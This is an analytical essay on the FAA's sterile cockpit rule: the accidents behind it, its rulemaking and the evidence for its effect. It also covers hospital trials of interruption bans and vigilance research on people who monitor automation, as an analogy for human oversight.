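# The FAA sterile cockpit rule as an analogy for attention in human oversight of automation

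## What does the sterile cockpit rule require, and why was it written?

The sterile cockpit rule is a 1981 United States regulation that bans airline pilots from non-essential duties, conversation and other activity during the busiest parts of a flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, wrote it to prevent distractions when pilots have a great deal to do at once. The rule for airlines is section 121.542 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and section 135.100 repeats it for air taxi and charter operators. The rule is an appealing model for human oversight, meaning the assigned work of monitoring an automated or AI system and intervening to prevent harm. Whether it suits that work depends on what it protects pilots from and for how long.

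### Eastern Air Lines 212

On the morning of 11 September 1974, Eastern Air Lines Flight 212, a DC-9 with 82 people aboard, flew into a cornfield 3.3 miles short of the runway at Charlotte, North Carolina. Seventy-one of them died within a week, and another passenger died 29 days after the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no fault in the aircraft or the ground navigation aids. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc* (1975) reconstructs the approach from the cockpit voice and flight data recorders.

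The first officer was flying, while the captain handled the radio and the checklists. There was patchy ground fog. The approach was "nonprecision", meaning it gave the pilots no guidance on height, so they had to use their altimeters to descend in steps and stay at or above 1,800 feet until they passed a point called Ross Intersection. During the descent they chatted on and off about things unrelated to the flight, stopping between two and three minutes before impact. Then they saw a tower at Carowinds, an amusement park near their path, and took 35 seconds and a dozen remarks to work out whether it was the one they had in mind. During those 35 seconds the aircraft descended through 1,800 feet, and it was still 1.5 nautical miles short of Ross when they finished.

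When a terrain warning sounded at 1,000 feet above the ground, the crew silenced it and kept descending. They crossed Ross 450 feet too low and much too fast, and the captain skipped three altitude callouts the airline required. A few seconds before impact, one of the crew remarked that all they had to do was find the airport.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's lack of altitude awareness, owing to poor discipline in following procedures, rather than the conversation itself. It judged the conversation distracting and thought the lax atmosphere behind it contributed to the accident, but its formal findings describe the talk as "symptomatic of a lax atmosphere in the cockpit". The Board could not determine precisely why the crew lost track of their height, and it offered a second possibility that it called speculative. Eastern's crews set their main altimeters to show height above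 the airfield, but the captain had briefed the crossing height as a figure above sea level. The first officer may have glanced at 670 feet, read it as 1,670, and believed he had a thousand feet to spare.

The accident supports two readings. If idle talk takes up attention when a pilot should be watching the altimeter, as the Carowinds discussion seems to have done, a ban addresses the problem directly. If the talk is a sign that the crew has stopped taking procedures seriously, a ban stops the talk but may not change the attitude. A quiet cockpit also does little about the terrain warning. Pilots' testimony at the hearing led the Board to suspect that many of them regarded that alarm as a nuisance.

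The NTSB had already responded in October 1974 with two recommendations on pilots' professional standards, citing five earlier approach accidents. The FAA agreed with both and began setting up a liaison with airline managements and pilots' organisations, but it did not propose a regulation until 1980.

### What the text forbids

The FAA published the final rule on 19 January 1981 in *Elimination of Duties and Activities of Flight Crewmembers Not Required* (1981). The rule has three short paragraphs.

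Paragraph (a) covers duties, meaning the work an airline gives its pilots. During a critical phase of flight, no airline may require, and no crew member may perform, any duty that is not needed to operate the aircraft safely. Examples of prohibited duties are radio calls to the company to order galley supplies or confirm passengers' connections, announcements that advertise the airline or point out sights, and filling out payroll forms. A pilot might do any of these conscientiously, because the employer wants them done.

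Paragraph (b) covers what people in the cockpit do by choice. No crew member may engage in, and no captain may permit, any activity that could distract a crew member or interfere with the crew's duties. The examples given are eating meals, non-essential conversation in the cockpit, non-essential communication between cabin and cockpit, and reading material unrelated to the flight. Because the standard is "could", an inspector need not show that anybody lost concentration. In its commentary, the FAA described extraneous conversation as talk unrelated to safe operation, "such as discussions concerning politics or the passing scenery", which would include talk about the Carowinds tower.

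Paragraph (c) defines the critical phases as taxi, takeoff, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. A short flight that cruises at 8,000 feet is therefore outside the critical phases from when it levels off until it begins its descent. In August 2026, the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, still included all three paragraphs in *Flight crewmember duties* (1981), along with a fourth, added in 2014, on personal devices.

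### How the FAA arrived at it

After the FAA published its proposed rule in August 1980, several of the eighteen commenters argued that airlines' own sterile cockpit procedures already worked well and that voluntary adoption was better. The FAA replied that its attempts to encourage such procedures had been "not totally successful", and pointed to hundreds of recent reports of cockpit distraction and to continuing accidents. It added that company policy lacks the force of law. Other commenters thought the existing regulations were sufficient because the captain already had full authority over the aircraft and careless or reckless flying was already illegal. The FAA replied that none of those regulations specifically banned non-essential work at critical moments.

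The proposal counted every part of a flight except cruise as critical, and so subject to the ban. Industry commenters objected that short "up and down" flights have hardly any cruise, so a crew might be under the ban from gate to gate. They asked for a fixed altitude instead. The FAA agreed and exempted climb and descent above 10,000 feet.

The FAA made no similar concession on the list of banned duties. Several commenters called the list vague because it was open-ended, and wanted each airline to decide which duties were unnecessary and submit a procedure for approval. The FAA let airlines add examples to their manuals, but held them all to the same federal minimum. The refusal makes sense because paragraph (a) restricts what an airline can demand of its crew, and an airline that wrote its own list would be deciding which of its own demands to ban.

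One commenter wanted taxi left out of the rule because accidents on the ground are extremely rare. The FAA kept it in, citing the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, which killed 583 people, and a 1972 collision that killed ten. It did not argue that idle talk or paperwork contributed to either collision, so the examples show only how bad a taxiing accident can be. The rule was to take effect on 18 May 1981. While the White House budget office reviewed it, the FAA postponed this date to 18 June and then, in a June 1981 notice under the same title, to 18 July.

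### The evidence in 1981

The statistical case for the rule came from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, an FAA and NASA program that collects reports of errors and incidents. The FAA said it had reviewed 475 examples of cockpit distraction from July 1976 to March 1980. In its table, altitude alerts account for 209 of them, aircraft equipment malfunctions for 91, cockpit displays for 60, checklists for 40, ground proximity warnings for 39, false alarms for 20, and other alerts and warnings for 16.

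The rows add up to 475, and none is for conversation, paperwork, meals or company radio calls. The FAA said that it had also reviewed reports in categories such as public address announcements, flight attendants and extraneous conversation, but it gave no numbers for them. The categories it did count are hard to interpret. "Altitude alert" might name what distracted a pilot, or what a distracted pilot missed. If the categories name distractions, the rule would have prevented few of these errors, because a pilot has to deal with an alert or a malfunction. If they name what pilots missed, the table doesn't show what distracted them. The table is decent evidence that distraction was common in the cockpit, but it gives little indication of how much came from the activities that the FAA was about to ban.

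The agency also relied on the collision over San Diego on 25 September 1978 between a Pacific Southwest Airlines (PSA) Boeing 727 and a small Cessna, which killed 144 people. The FAA's *Boeing 727-214 and Cessna 172*, a later case study, recounts that the airliner's crew told the controller they had the Cessna in sight and accepted responsibility for keeping clear of it. They then lost sight of it, believed they had passed it, and never plainly told the controller that they could no longer see it. The NTSB named that failure as the probable cause, with air traffic procedures as a contributing factor. The case study reproduces fifteen findings by the Board, none of which mentions cockpit conversation.

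Idle talk in the cockpit earlier in the descent had stopped once the crew reported the Cessna in sight, so the NTSB wrote that the conversation was "not causal", though it illustrated the dangers of that kind of cockpit environment during an approach. The FAA quoted this finding in its 1981 commentary, but also listed San Diego among accidents in which unnecessary activities such as extraneous conversation had "been found to play a part". *Sterile Flight Deck*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, goes further and explains the rule as a response to a series of accidents caused by crews who were distracted by non-essential conversation and activities. That is a defensible simplification for Charlotte, but it contradicts the investigators' finding on San Diego.

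None of this makes the rule a bad one, because the FAA's argument rested as much on a plausible mechanism as on its data. When a crew must complete many complex tasks in a short time, one more task can keep them from doing something essential, such as lowering the landing gear. But this argument is about busy people, and one of the comments showed its limits.

### The case for talking

The commenter argued that conversation can sometimes make flying safer by keeping the crew alert. The FAA had rejected most of the other objections in the docket, but it wrote that this comment had "considerable merit" and was part of the reason it had narrowed the definition of critical phases. The 10,000-foot line was therefore meant to let pilots talk during the long stretches of flight when they might need conversation to stay alert, as well as to accommodate short-haul airlines.

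The agency then explained that a ban was still safe below that altitude because it would cover only a relatively short part of the flight. It thereby accepted that silence reduces alertness, but considered the loss small when the silence is brief and the crew has plenty to do. If the silence were long and the crew had little to do, the FAA's reasoning would no longer support a ban and might even count against one.

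Much human oversight lacks both. A person who watches a reliable system may have almost nothing to do for hours, and researchers have names for what tends to go wrong. Underload is when a task demands so little that attention drifts. The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's detection of rare signals over time on watch. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system because it has usually been right. The commenter of 1980 was in effect worried about underload, and the FAA addressed the concern by not applying its rule during the hours when underload was likely.

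### The working parts

Copying the rule elsewhere means reproducing its six parts: a defined interval, a protected person, a banned class of activity, a duty on the employer, an exception for safety messages, and enforcement.

Pilots can easily recognise when the rule applies, mostly by checking whether the altimeter reads below 10,000 feet, so they do not have to judge their own workload during a busy period. Some operators choose to apply the rule more widely. SKYbrary mentions a ceiling of 18,000 feet and a version that starts at the top of the descent.

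The rule protects the pilot on duty from distraction by anyone else in the cockpit. The proposed version covered only the required crew. After a comment about off-duty colleagues riding in the spare seat, the FAA made the captain responsible for stopping distracting activity by any occupant. On small charter aircraft, where passengers may sit in the same compartment as the pilot, the FAA also expected the operator to brief them.

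The rule bans any activity that safe operation does not require, and gives a handful of examples. Employers must apply the same test to the work they assign. An airline that requires payroll forms during the descent breaks the rule, even if the pilot fills them in willingly and quietly.

The exception for safety messages is not a separate clause but follows from the word "nonessential". The FAA spelled it out only when a commenter asked whether a flight attendant could come forward to report an illness. The agency said that a serious illness or disturbance would justify the interruption, but a broken film projector or coffee maker would not. For cases in between, it relied on good judgment and training. Cabin crew must therefore weigh the importance of a message against a cockpit workload they cannot see. Another commenter feared that the rule would breed distrust between cabin and cockpit,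 and the FAA again answered that the ban applied only for a short period.

The FAA relied on inspectors to enforce the rule by checking airlines' manuals and procedures and observing crews in flight. According to *Proficient Pilot*, a column from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, pilots resisted the rule at first, but most airline pilots came to accept that it helps. A similar regulation probably could not work in private flying, according to the column, because nobody could detect a breach without a cockpit voice recorder. Airliners carry recorders, but the NTSB listened to the Charlotte tape because the aircraft had crashed, and crews know when an inspector is listening from the spare seat.

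## Do sterile periods reduce errors, and what do they cost?

Pilots kept breaking the rule after 1981, mostly unintentionally, and some reported it. Sumwalt (1993), in *The Sterile Cockpit*, reviewed 63 reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System that analysts had already coded as relevant to the rule. In 48% of them, the aircraft had strayed from its altitude. Course deviations, runway transgressions and distractions with no particular consequence made up 14% each, takeoffs or landings without clearance 8%, and near mid-air collisions 2%. The most common breach was conversation between the pilots. Visits and calls from flight attendants came second, in almost a quarter of the reports, ahead of company radio calls, passenger announcements and sightseeing. One captain left the air traffic control frequency to tell maintenance about a minor fault in the cabin. The first officer, handling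 both the aircraft and the radio alone, missed several calls, and the flight lost its place in the landing sequence.

Sumwalt separated what distracted each crew from what then went wrong, which the FAA's 1981 table did not do. But a collection of reports containing only breaches cannot show how much the rule prevents. Suppose crews chat during one descent in ten. If chatting crews also account for one altitude deviation in ten, chatting makes no difference, yet a reviewer could still collect many reports of deviations by crews who had been chatting. To estimate the rule's effect, Sumwalt would have needed to know how often crews talk without incident and how often silent crews miss an altitude. Pilots also choose which incidents to report and what to blame for them.

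The best-documented breach since then came on 12 February 2009, when Colgan Air Flight 3407 stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York. The captain responded to the stall warning by pulling back on the controls, and the crash killed all 49 people aboard and one on the ground, according to the FAA's *Bombardier DHC-8-400*. Investigators counted 3 minutes and 11 seconds of off-topic conversation late in the flight. It delayed the checklists but ended about two minutes before the airspeed display first warned of low speed, and neither pilot acted on that warning. The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) therefore blames the conversation indirectly. The pilots had "squandered time and their attention", and the captain's poor management of the flight had made errors harder to catch in time. As at Charlotte, the conversation may have been a cause or only a symptom.

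In a statistic the NTSB took from observers aboard airline flights, pilots who intentionally departed from standard procedures were three times more likely to make other kinds of error. This is ambiguous in the same way, because the departures may have caused the errors, or careless pilots may do more of both.

In August 2006, the crew of Comair Flight 5191 also broke the rule, chatting while they taxied. They then tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 of the 50 people aboard died. Four months earlier, the FAA had reminded airlines about sterile cockpit discipline, but the NTSB called the reminder's lasting effect "questionable". Most of the Colgan pilots investigators interviewed said that colleagues rarely broke the rule, and neither the company nor the FAA had noticed a problem. Yet neither pilot on Flight 3407 seemed to hesitate before chatting, which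 led the NTSB to think that such talk was not unusual at the airline. It concluded that a "continuing number of accidents" involved a breakdown in sterile cockpit discipline. This is evidence that crews don't always obey the rule and that inspectors seldom catch them, but we can't tell from it how many accidents the rule has prevented.

Neither Sumwalt nor the NTSB compares error rates before and after 1981. Sloane, Donkin and colleagues (2023), in *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making*, write that other fields adopted the rule because it was "so successful in aviation", but they give no figures. Nobody in this literature has measured the rule's effect. A before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret because airlines changed much else in those decades. In 1998, for instance, the FAA made training in crew communication and coordination compulsory.

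### Tests in hospitals

Hospitals can test sterile periods in a way that airlines cannot, by introducing them on some wards and not others. Most of the research concerns medication rounds, in which one nurse does a task with a clear beginning and end. A sterile period works there only if it reduces interruptions and fewer interruptions lead to fewer errors.

Interruptions seem to cause errors. Westbrook, Woods and colleagues (2010), in *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors*, studied nurses at two hospitals. The nurses made clinical errors in 25.3% of uninterrupted drug administrations and in 38.9% of those with three interruptions. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% without interruption and 4.7% with four. Difficult patients may attract both interruptions and mistakes, so these figures don't establish that interruptions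 cause errors. Santomauro and colleagues tested this more directly in a simulated intensive care unit, where they interrupted some nurses 3 times and others 12 times. *Nurses' Work Interruptions and Responses* (Hong and Lee, 2025) reports that the nurses interrupted 12 times made clinical errors at twice the rate of the others, and procedural failures at 1.2 times the rate. But it took four times as many interruptions to double the clinical errors, and few measures on a real ward change the number of interruptions that much.

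Some early studies still reported large gains. In 2014 Verweij and colleagues compared the same wards before and after nurses began wearing "do not disturb" tabards, and found 75% fewer interruptions and 66% fewer medication errors. Sloane and colleagues cite both figures as evidence that vests can promote safety. However, the study had no control group, and Verweij and colleagues thought the tabard was not the only cause of the improvement. The most frequent errors were failing to identify the patient, giving a drug at the wrong time and recording it wrongly, while wrong drugs, doses and routes were rare. A nurse who knows that a study is under way can easily become more careful about checking a wristband, whether or not anyone interrupts.

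A trial on three cardiac units, one of them a control, gave unclear results. According to Patient Safety Solutions' newsletter *Can You Really Limit Interruptions* (2016), interruptions on one unit fell from 23% to 4% and errors from 11% to 3% after staff adopted a package of measures. Total interruptions did not change on the second unit, which adopted the same package, and they rose on the control unit. The newsletter concludes that the design could not show that the drop in interruptions caused the drop in errors.

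A review by Raban and Westbrook (2014) found weak evidence that such measures reduce interruptions and very limited evidence that they reduce errors. *Evidence Briefings on Interventions* (2021), from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, reports eleven studies that found a significant reduction in interruptions and five that found a significant reduction in errors. Only two of the studies were randomised, and one of those found no significant difference in either outcome. The Commission advised hospitals to be cautious about adopting the measures until controlled trials had tested them.

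In one of the better trials, *Effectiveness of a 'Do not interrupt' bundled intervention to reduce interruptions* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2017), researchers randomly assigned four of eight wards at an Adelaide teaching hospital to a package of vests, staff and patient education, reminders and ways of diverting people who wanted the nurse. Observers watched 227 nurses give 4,781 medications. On the wards with the package, interruptions unrelated to the medication fell from 50 to 34 per 100 administrations. After adjustment, this was a reduction of 15 per 100 compared with the control wards. The evidence that the package reduced interruptions is solid, but the researchers did not measure errors. The nurses found the vests hot, cumbersome and time-consuming, and only 48% of those who answered a survey would have supported the package as hospital policy.

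In *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors*, Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues (2021) measured errors in four French hospitals. They randomised whole units, since a vest affects everyone who works around the nurse. Vests and posters were used in 14 units, and 15 carried on as usual. Observers followed 178 nurses on 383 rounds, and pharmacists who did not know which units had vests compared what each patient received with the prescription. Nurses made at least one error in 7.09% of doses on the vest units and 6.23% on the control units. The difference was not statistically significant, but the paper gives two p-values for it, 0.192 in the abstract and 0.355 in the results.

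During this trial, interruptions rose slightly on the units where nurses wore vests, from 13.4% of doses to 15.04%, and fell on the control units, from 23.78% to 20.75%. The vest units had the lower rate during the trial, but they also had it before the vests were introduced. Poor compliance cannot explain the failure, because nurses wore the vest for 90% of the doses observed. More than a quarter of survey respondents thought the vest made people interrupt them more.

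Neither trial shows whether reducing interruptions reduces errors. The vest in the French trial did not reduce interruptions, and the Adelaide package reduced them somewhat, but nobody counted the errors. The French trial is still good evidence against the vest, although it could have missed a modest benefit. Berdot and colleagues planned its size to detect a 45% fall in errors, a figure they took from a study of barcode scanning, which, unlike a vest, physically blocks some mistakes. The two groups of units also had different error rates before the vests were introduced, 4.94% and 6.44%.

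In *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* (2014), Prakash, Koczmara and colleagues deliberately separated the two outcomes in an experiment in Toronto. They built a mock chemotherapy unit, hired actors to interrupt nurses at set moments, and planted mistakes for the nurses to find. They tested 18 nurses without help and 19 with aids that included a transparent booth for checking drugs, a fixed order of checks, timers, signs and reading the patient's details aloud. The actors interrupted both groups on the same schedule.

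With the aids, the share of nurses who failed to notice a wrong volume in a syringe fell from 89% to 58%, and the share who gave an injection at the wrong speed fell from 89% to 32%. Errors in programming an infusion pump fell from 39% to 5%. The aids made no significant difference to whether nurses caught a wrong drug name, a wrong dose or a wrong patient. The groups were small, and the nurses had practised with the aids for half an hour just before the test, so the gains on a working ward might well be smaller. These errors fell even though interruptions did not, so helping people recover from an interruption may be as useful as preventing it.

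The study that copies aviation most openly concerns surgical ward rounds. In *A Simple Solution for a Complex Problem*, Treloar, Herath and colleagues (2025) filmed 71 ordinary bedside visits at an Australian hospital and then 70 under "sterile cockpit" rules. The team leader declared the start and end of the sterile period for each patient. During that period, staff could not hold side conversations and could interrupt only for a medical emergency. The junior doctor taking notes had to read the plan back before the team moved on.

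Interruptions fell from an average of 0.4 to 0.2 per visit, and side conversations from 1.5 to 0.4. The share of important points recorded accurately in the notes rose from 63.6% to 77.9%. But each group had 15 documentation errors on important points, which suggests that the doctors left out less but wrote down just as many wrong things. Reading the plan back could explain the more complete notes even if the silence had no effect, since the note-takers did it in 91% of the sterile visits and almost never before. The study was also not randomised, and the senior doctors changed between its two halves. Men led 65 of the 71 ordinary visits and 27 of the 70 sterile ones.

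### Warnings that nobody passes on

Some interruptions carry information the busy person needs. In Adelaide, roughly one in eight interruptions concerned the medication the nurse was handling. Hong and Lee point out that interruptions also bring urgent requests for help, and that casual contact makes patients comfortable enough to mention things they have not told a doctor. Vests can discourage all of this. Berdot and colleagues cite research in which surgical patients reported that red tabards inhibited them from raising urgent matters with nurses. Santomauro and colleagues describe another study in which vests reduced interruptions from patients while those from other nurses increased. If that pattern is common, vests work best on the people with the least power to insist. Sloane and colleagues note that several hospital teams gave up on vests for fear of implying that patients should not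 "bother" a nurse.

Aviation has a clear example of the same problem. On 5 September 1995 a Northwest Airlines DC-10 bound for Frankfurt landed by mistake in Brussels, about 200 miles away. Moving maps in the cabin showed where the aircraft was, and some of the cabin crew wondered whether hijackers had seized it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, the sterile cockpit rule made them reluctant to contact the pilots when they realised that the aircraft was about to land at the wrong airport. The rule can hardly explain why they had not called earlier, while the aircraft was still above 10,000 feet.

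The 1989 crash at Dryden, Ontario, is a more serious case of withheld information but weaker evidence against the rule. An Air Ontario Fokker F-28 took off in heavy snow on 10 March with 69 people aboard and crashed almost at once, killing 24. According to the official *Moshansky enquiry report*, a captain who was aboard but not flying the aircraft testified that only 10 to 20% of the snow blew off the wing as the aircraft gathered speed. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts that passengers had already worried that the wings needed de-icing, and that the two flight attendants had been reluctant to tell the pilots.

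The surviving flight attendant explained that pilots and cabin crew were friends, but "we work as two crews", and that the pilots saw the cabin crew as people who served coffee and lunch. The Flight Safety Foundation adds that the airline's training for flight attendants had no technical content on what snow and ice do to a wing. Neither the difference in status nor the gap in training involved a ban on conversation, and the FAA's rule did not apply to a Canadian airline flying between Canadian cities. But Dryden does show how little it takes to keep a cabin crew quiet, and a ban on non-essential contact gives people who already hesitate to speak up another reason to hesitate.

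Rebecca Chute and Earl Wiener studied relations between cockpit and cabin crews in the 1990s and found that flight attendants sometimes interrupt pilots at bad moments and sometimes hold back safety information. *Cockpit and Cabin Crews* (Chute and Wiener, 1994) opens with a pilot's complaint about a flight attendant who opened the cockpit door well below 10,000 feet, during a busy approach. *Cockpit/Cabin Communication* (Chute and Wiener, 1996) examines how cabin crew decide whether to tell the pilots about something they think is safety-critical. The first reason it gives for holding back is the flight attendant's own doubt about whether the information is accurate or important. The sterile cockpit rule makes this existing doubt matter more, because it allows contact only when the message is essential.

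Cabin crew can therefore fail in two ways, both of which the Flight Safety Foundation reported in 1992. They called the cockpit with needless questions at bad moments, and they failed to report things the pilots should have known. Measures against the first failure tend to encourage the second. Sumwalt advised captains to ask cabin crew to call or visit during the sterile period only "for reasons of great urgency", which is a stricter test than the rule's own. A flight attendant who sees something odd on a wing but isn't sure what it means might reasonably conclude that it isn't urgent enough to report.

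The rule's exception for safety messages would have covered a call about ice on the wings or a landing at the wrong airport, but it depends on cabin crew recognising which messages are essential, and many have felt unqualified to do so. *Evaluation of Cabin Crew Technical Knowledge*, a NASA study, draws on Chute and Wiener's finding that flight attendants lacked confidence in describing mechanical parts and malfunctions. Training could address this by teaching them what ice on a wing looks like and that an uncertain report is still worth making. The FAA's guidance on communication between flight and cabin crews, *AC 120-48A*, refers airlines to Chute and Wiener's papers. But according to the Flight Safety Foundation, surveys of 263 flight attendants in 2011 and 264 pilots in 2012 suggested that the reluctance seen at Dryden still impeded safety messages.

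Another remedy, tried in the Australian ward rounds, was to require the team leader to invite nurses and other staff to add anything they knew before the team left each patient. If the leader remembers, a nurse doesn't have to decide whether a doubt is worth an interruption. When a nurse was present, leaders gave the invitation in 42% of the sterile visits, compared with 31% of the ordinary ones.

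## Does banning distractions keep a person who monitors automation attentive?

The sterile cockpit rule lets pilots talk, eat and read in cruise above 10,000 feet, where much of their work is monitoring an autopilot. On 21 October 2009, two Northwest Airlines pilots flying an Airbus A320 from San Diego to Minneapolis stopped monitoring theirs. They went 1 hour and 17 minutes without radio contact and flew about 150 miles past their destination at 37,000 feet. Nobody was hurt, and both pilots said they had stayed awake.

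### Northwest 188

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* traces the incident to a small slip. At 6:57 pm Central time, the first officer correctly read back a new radio frequency from a Denver controller. Pilots of that aircraft select a frequency with a dial and then press a button to activate it. The first officer probably turned the dial but never pressed the button. Around this time, a flight attendant brought dinner and the captain left for the lavatory. Security procedures required the flight attendant to stay in the cockpit until the captain returned. The NTSB concluded that these interruptions led the first officer to leave the change unfinished, and the captain was not there to notice.

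After dinner the pilots discussed a confusing new computer system for bidding on monthly schedules, which the airline had adopted in its merger with Delta. The captain, unhappy with his November results, opened a laptop to show them to the first officer. A few minutes later the first officer opened another and began explaining how the system worked. They heard chatter on the radio but not their own call sign. They saw none of the eight text messages that the airline's dispatchers sent. They also missed at least nine messages on the cockpit displays as they approached Minneapolis with no landing data entered. None of these alerts made a sound. The captain later estimated that the conversation had lasted about 15 minutes.

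It ended when a flight attendant called to ask when they would arrive, because some passengers had connecting flights. The captain looked down, found no flight plan on the display, and saw Duluth to the left and Eau Claire, Wisconsin, to the right. The sterile cockpit rule would have discouraged a call like that during a descent.

The air traffic controllers were slow to notice too. Nobody realised that the aircraft had not checked in until almost 30 minutes after its last transmission, by which time it had crossed two Denver sectors. Computers were passing it from one sector to the next, and controllers had no standard way to record whether a crew had made contact. They told investigators that they lost touch with aircraft several times a shift and usually got them back quickly, which the NTSB thought had made them complacent. The NTSB does not mention idle talk or laptops among the controllers.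 They had learned that silence was usually harmless, and a ban on distractions would not have changed that.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilots' failure to monitor the radio, the instruments and the flight's progress after unrelated conversation and activities distracted them. The 1981 rule did not apply in cruise, but airline policy already prohibited the laptops. Even if the pilots had obeyed that policy, the first officer would still have missed the frequency change, which came before either laptop was open. Without the laptops, they might have noticed the silence sooner, but they could also have kept talking about schedules.

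### A ban for the whole flight

Congress responded in 2012 by banning personal use of electronic devices at the controls. The FAA's *Prohibition on Personal Use of Electronic Devices on the Flight Deck* (2014) put the law into effect by adding paragraph (d) to section 121.542. Since April 2014, an airline pilot on duty in the cockpit may not use a phone, tablet or laptop for personal purposes from the start of taxi until the aircraft parks at the gate. Pilots may still use devices to operate the aircraft, and for emergency, safety-related or employment-related communication under procedures the FAA has approved. The FAA conceded that the Northwest pilots' discussion of their schedules might count as employment-related, but no approved procedure covered using laptops for it.

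Many of the 63 comments on the proposal came from pilots who opposed it. Some pointed out that crews had for decades stayed alert on long flights with newspapers, books and crosswords, and that tablets and e-readers had merely replaced the paper. They argued that without such diversions, pilots might become bored, lethargic and inattentive. A commenter had defended conversation on similar grounds in 1980. The FAA agreed that mental engagement in cruise helps keep a pilot alert, but replied that some activities are more likely than others to make pilots lose track of the flight.

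Its evidence was a 2009 study by Wickens and Alexander of attentional tunnelling, which means focusing on one display or activity for so long that one misses other important signals. They warned that realistic three-dimensional displays tend to "become an attention sink". But the study was about synthetic vision displays, which are flight instruments that show a computer-generated view of the terrain ahead. It did not compare reading a novel on an e-reader with reading it in paperback, yet paragraph (d) bans the e-reader in cruise and not the paperback. A better argument for treating electronic devices differently from paper is that a phone can interrupt a pilot and a crossword cannot. An article from the NBAA, the US business aviation association, cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini's view that people find it virtually impossible to ignore a ringing phone.

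The FAA had little room to compromise. When one commenter suggested letting one pilot use a device as long as the other did not, the FAA answered that the law covered both pilots at all times. Another commenter, a pilot, wanted the full sterile cockpit rule to cover the entire flight, but the FAA did not adopt that proposal.

### What pilots think about

The pilots who commented assumed that a person with nothing to read does not simply watch the instruments. Two simulator experiments support this assumption. In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) had 18 Boeing 747 pilots fly an arrival into New York. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task, another aspect of the flight such as planning ahead, or something unrelated. The pilots reported unrelated thoughts in 18% of their 144 answers.

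Pilots' attention depended most on whether they had something to do. They reported unrelated thoughts 25% of the time when neither pilot was operating the automation's controls, compared with 2% when one of them was. They also daydreamed more when the flight was going well (21%) than when they were missing an assigned altitude or speed (7%). With more automation, pilots had fewer immediate tasks and spent more time thinking ahead about the flight, but they did not daydream more. The problem may therefore not be limited to automation, and *Thoughts in Flight* suggests that people in any supervisory role may daydream when all is well.

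The second experiment comes close to testing the sterile cockpit rule itself. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) told 16 experienced pilots, who knew researchers were watching, to obey the rule throughout, so they had no off-topic conversation. For part of the session, each served as the "pilot monitoring", who watches while the other pilot flies and must call out as the aircraft nears each assigned altitude. The monitoring pilots still reported unrelated thoughts at 36% of the probes and missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%). Only one made every callout. The experiment shows that pilots can follow the rule and still miss callouts, but it had no comparison group free to chat, so it cannot show how much worse they would have done without the rule.

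Pilots often missed callouts because they were doing legitimate work. They made 82% of callouts when they were only monitoring, but 42% when they were also talking to air traffic control, talking to the other pilot or operating equipment, none of which the sterile cockpit rule bans. Daydreaming seemed to do less harm. Pilots who reported an unrelated thought at the next probe had made 77% of their callouts, compared with 85% for those whose minds were on the flight. This is a crude measure, because the probes could come up to two minutes after the callout, but it suggests that a second task interferes with monitoring more than a wandering mind does. A ban on distractions may therefore make a flight safer even if a pilot puts away a phone and daydreams instead.

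The timing of the daydreams also mattered. During arrivals, when assigned altitudes came with few breaks between them, pilots made 91% of callouts before reporting that their minds were on the flight and 68% before reporting that they were elsewhere. During approaches, which had long gaps between assigned altitudes, the pattern reversed, to 70% and 92%. On approach, 84% of unrelated thoughts occurred in those gaps. Casner and Schooler took this as circumstantial evidence that pilots often know when their minds are wandering and have some control over it.

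Being told to monitor may itself encourage daydreaming. With the highest level of automation engaged, both the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring were mostly watching a computer fly. Yet the same pilots reported unrelated thoughts 21% of the time when assigned to fly and 41% when assigned to monitor.

### Does attention run down?

The usual worry about a long watch is the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention over time. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023) cites a classic laboratory study in which even highly motivated people had difficulty keeping their attention on a display of rare events for more than about half an hour. Psychologists disagree about the cause. Some think watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than the watcher can replace them. Others think people learn how rarely anything happens and turn their attention to something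 more rewarding. A tired watcher needs rest if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, a rested watcher may lose attention just as quickly.

Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue that perfect vigilance is impossible in principle. The size of the decline outside the laboratory is less clear. Casner and Schooler cite Robert Mackie's 1987 point that people in real jobs seldom watch for long without other duties interrupting them. The pilots in their own study made as many callouts at the end of a flight segment as at the beginning, and were already daydreaming at the start. That fits the second account, since an experienced pilot knows in advance how little is likely to happen. But the segments lasted 16.5 minutes on average, so the result is weak evidence about attention in the fourth hour of a night crossing.

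The sessions in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) were much longer. Participants spent four hours supervising simulated unmanned vehicles that needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a master's thesis that Cummings supervised, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Groups of three sat together in a mock control room with phones, books, snacks and internet access. The best performer would win a $250 gift card. Hart had usable data from 30 people.

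Cummings and colleagues used video recordings to judge how attentive participants were. They were fully attentive 34% of the time, attentive while doing something else 22%, and distracted 44%. Most of the distraction came from phones, email, homework and books. Full attention declined over the four hours, but reaction times to the system's prompts generally got shorter, perhaps because people were learning the task.

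Four of the top five performers were distracted for more than a third of the session. The second-best scored only 1% below the winner by switching regularly between the task and other things. Cummings and colleagues report that this participant was distracted for almost a third of the time, but a later paper from the same laboratory gives a figure of about 45%. Cummings told MIT News that the question is whether people can pay enough attention "at the right time" to keep the system performing well.

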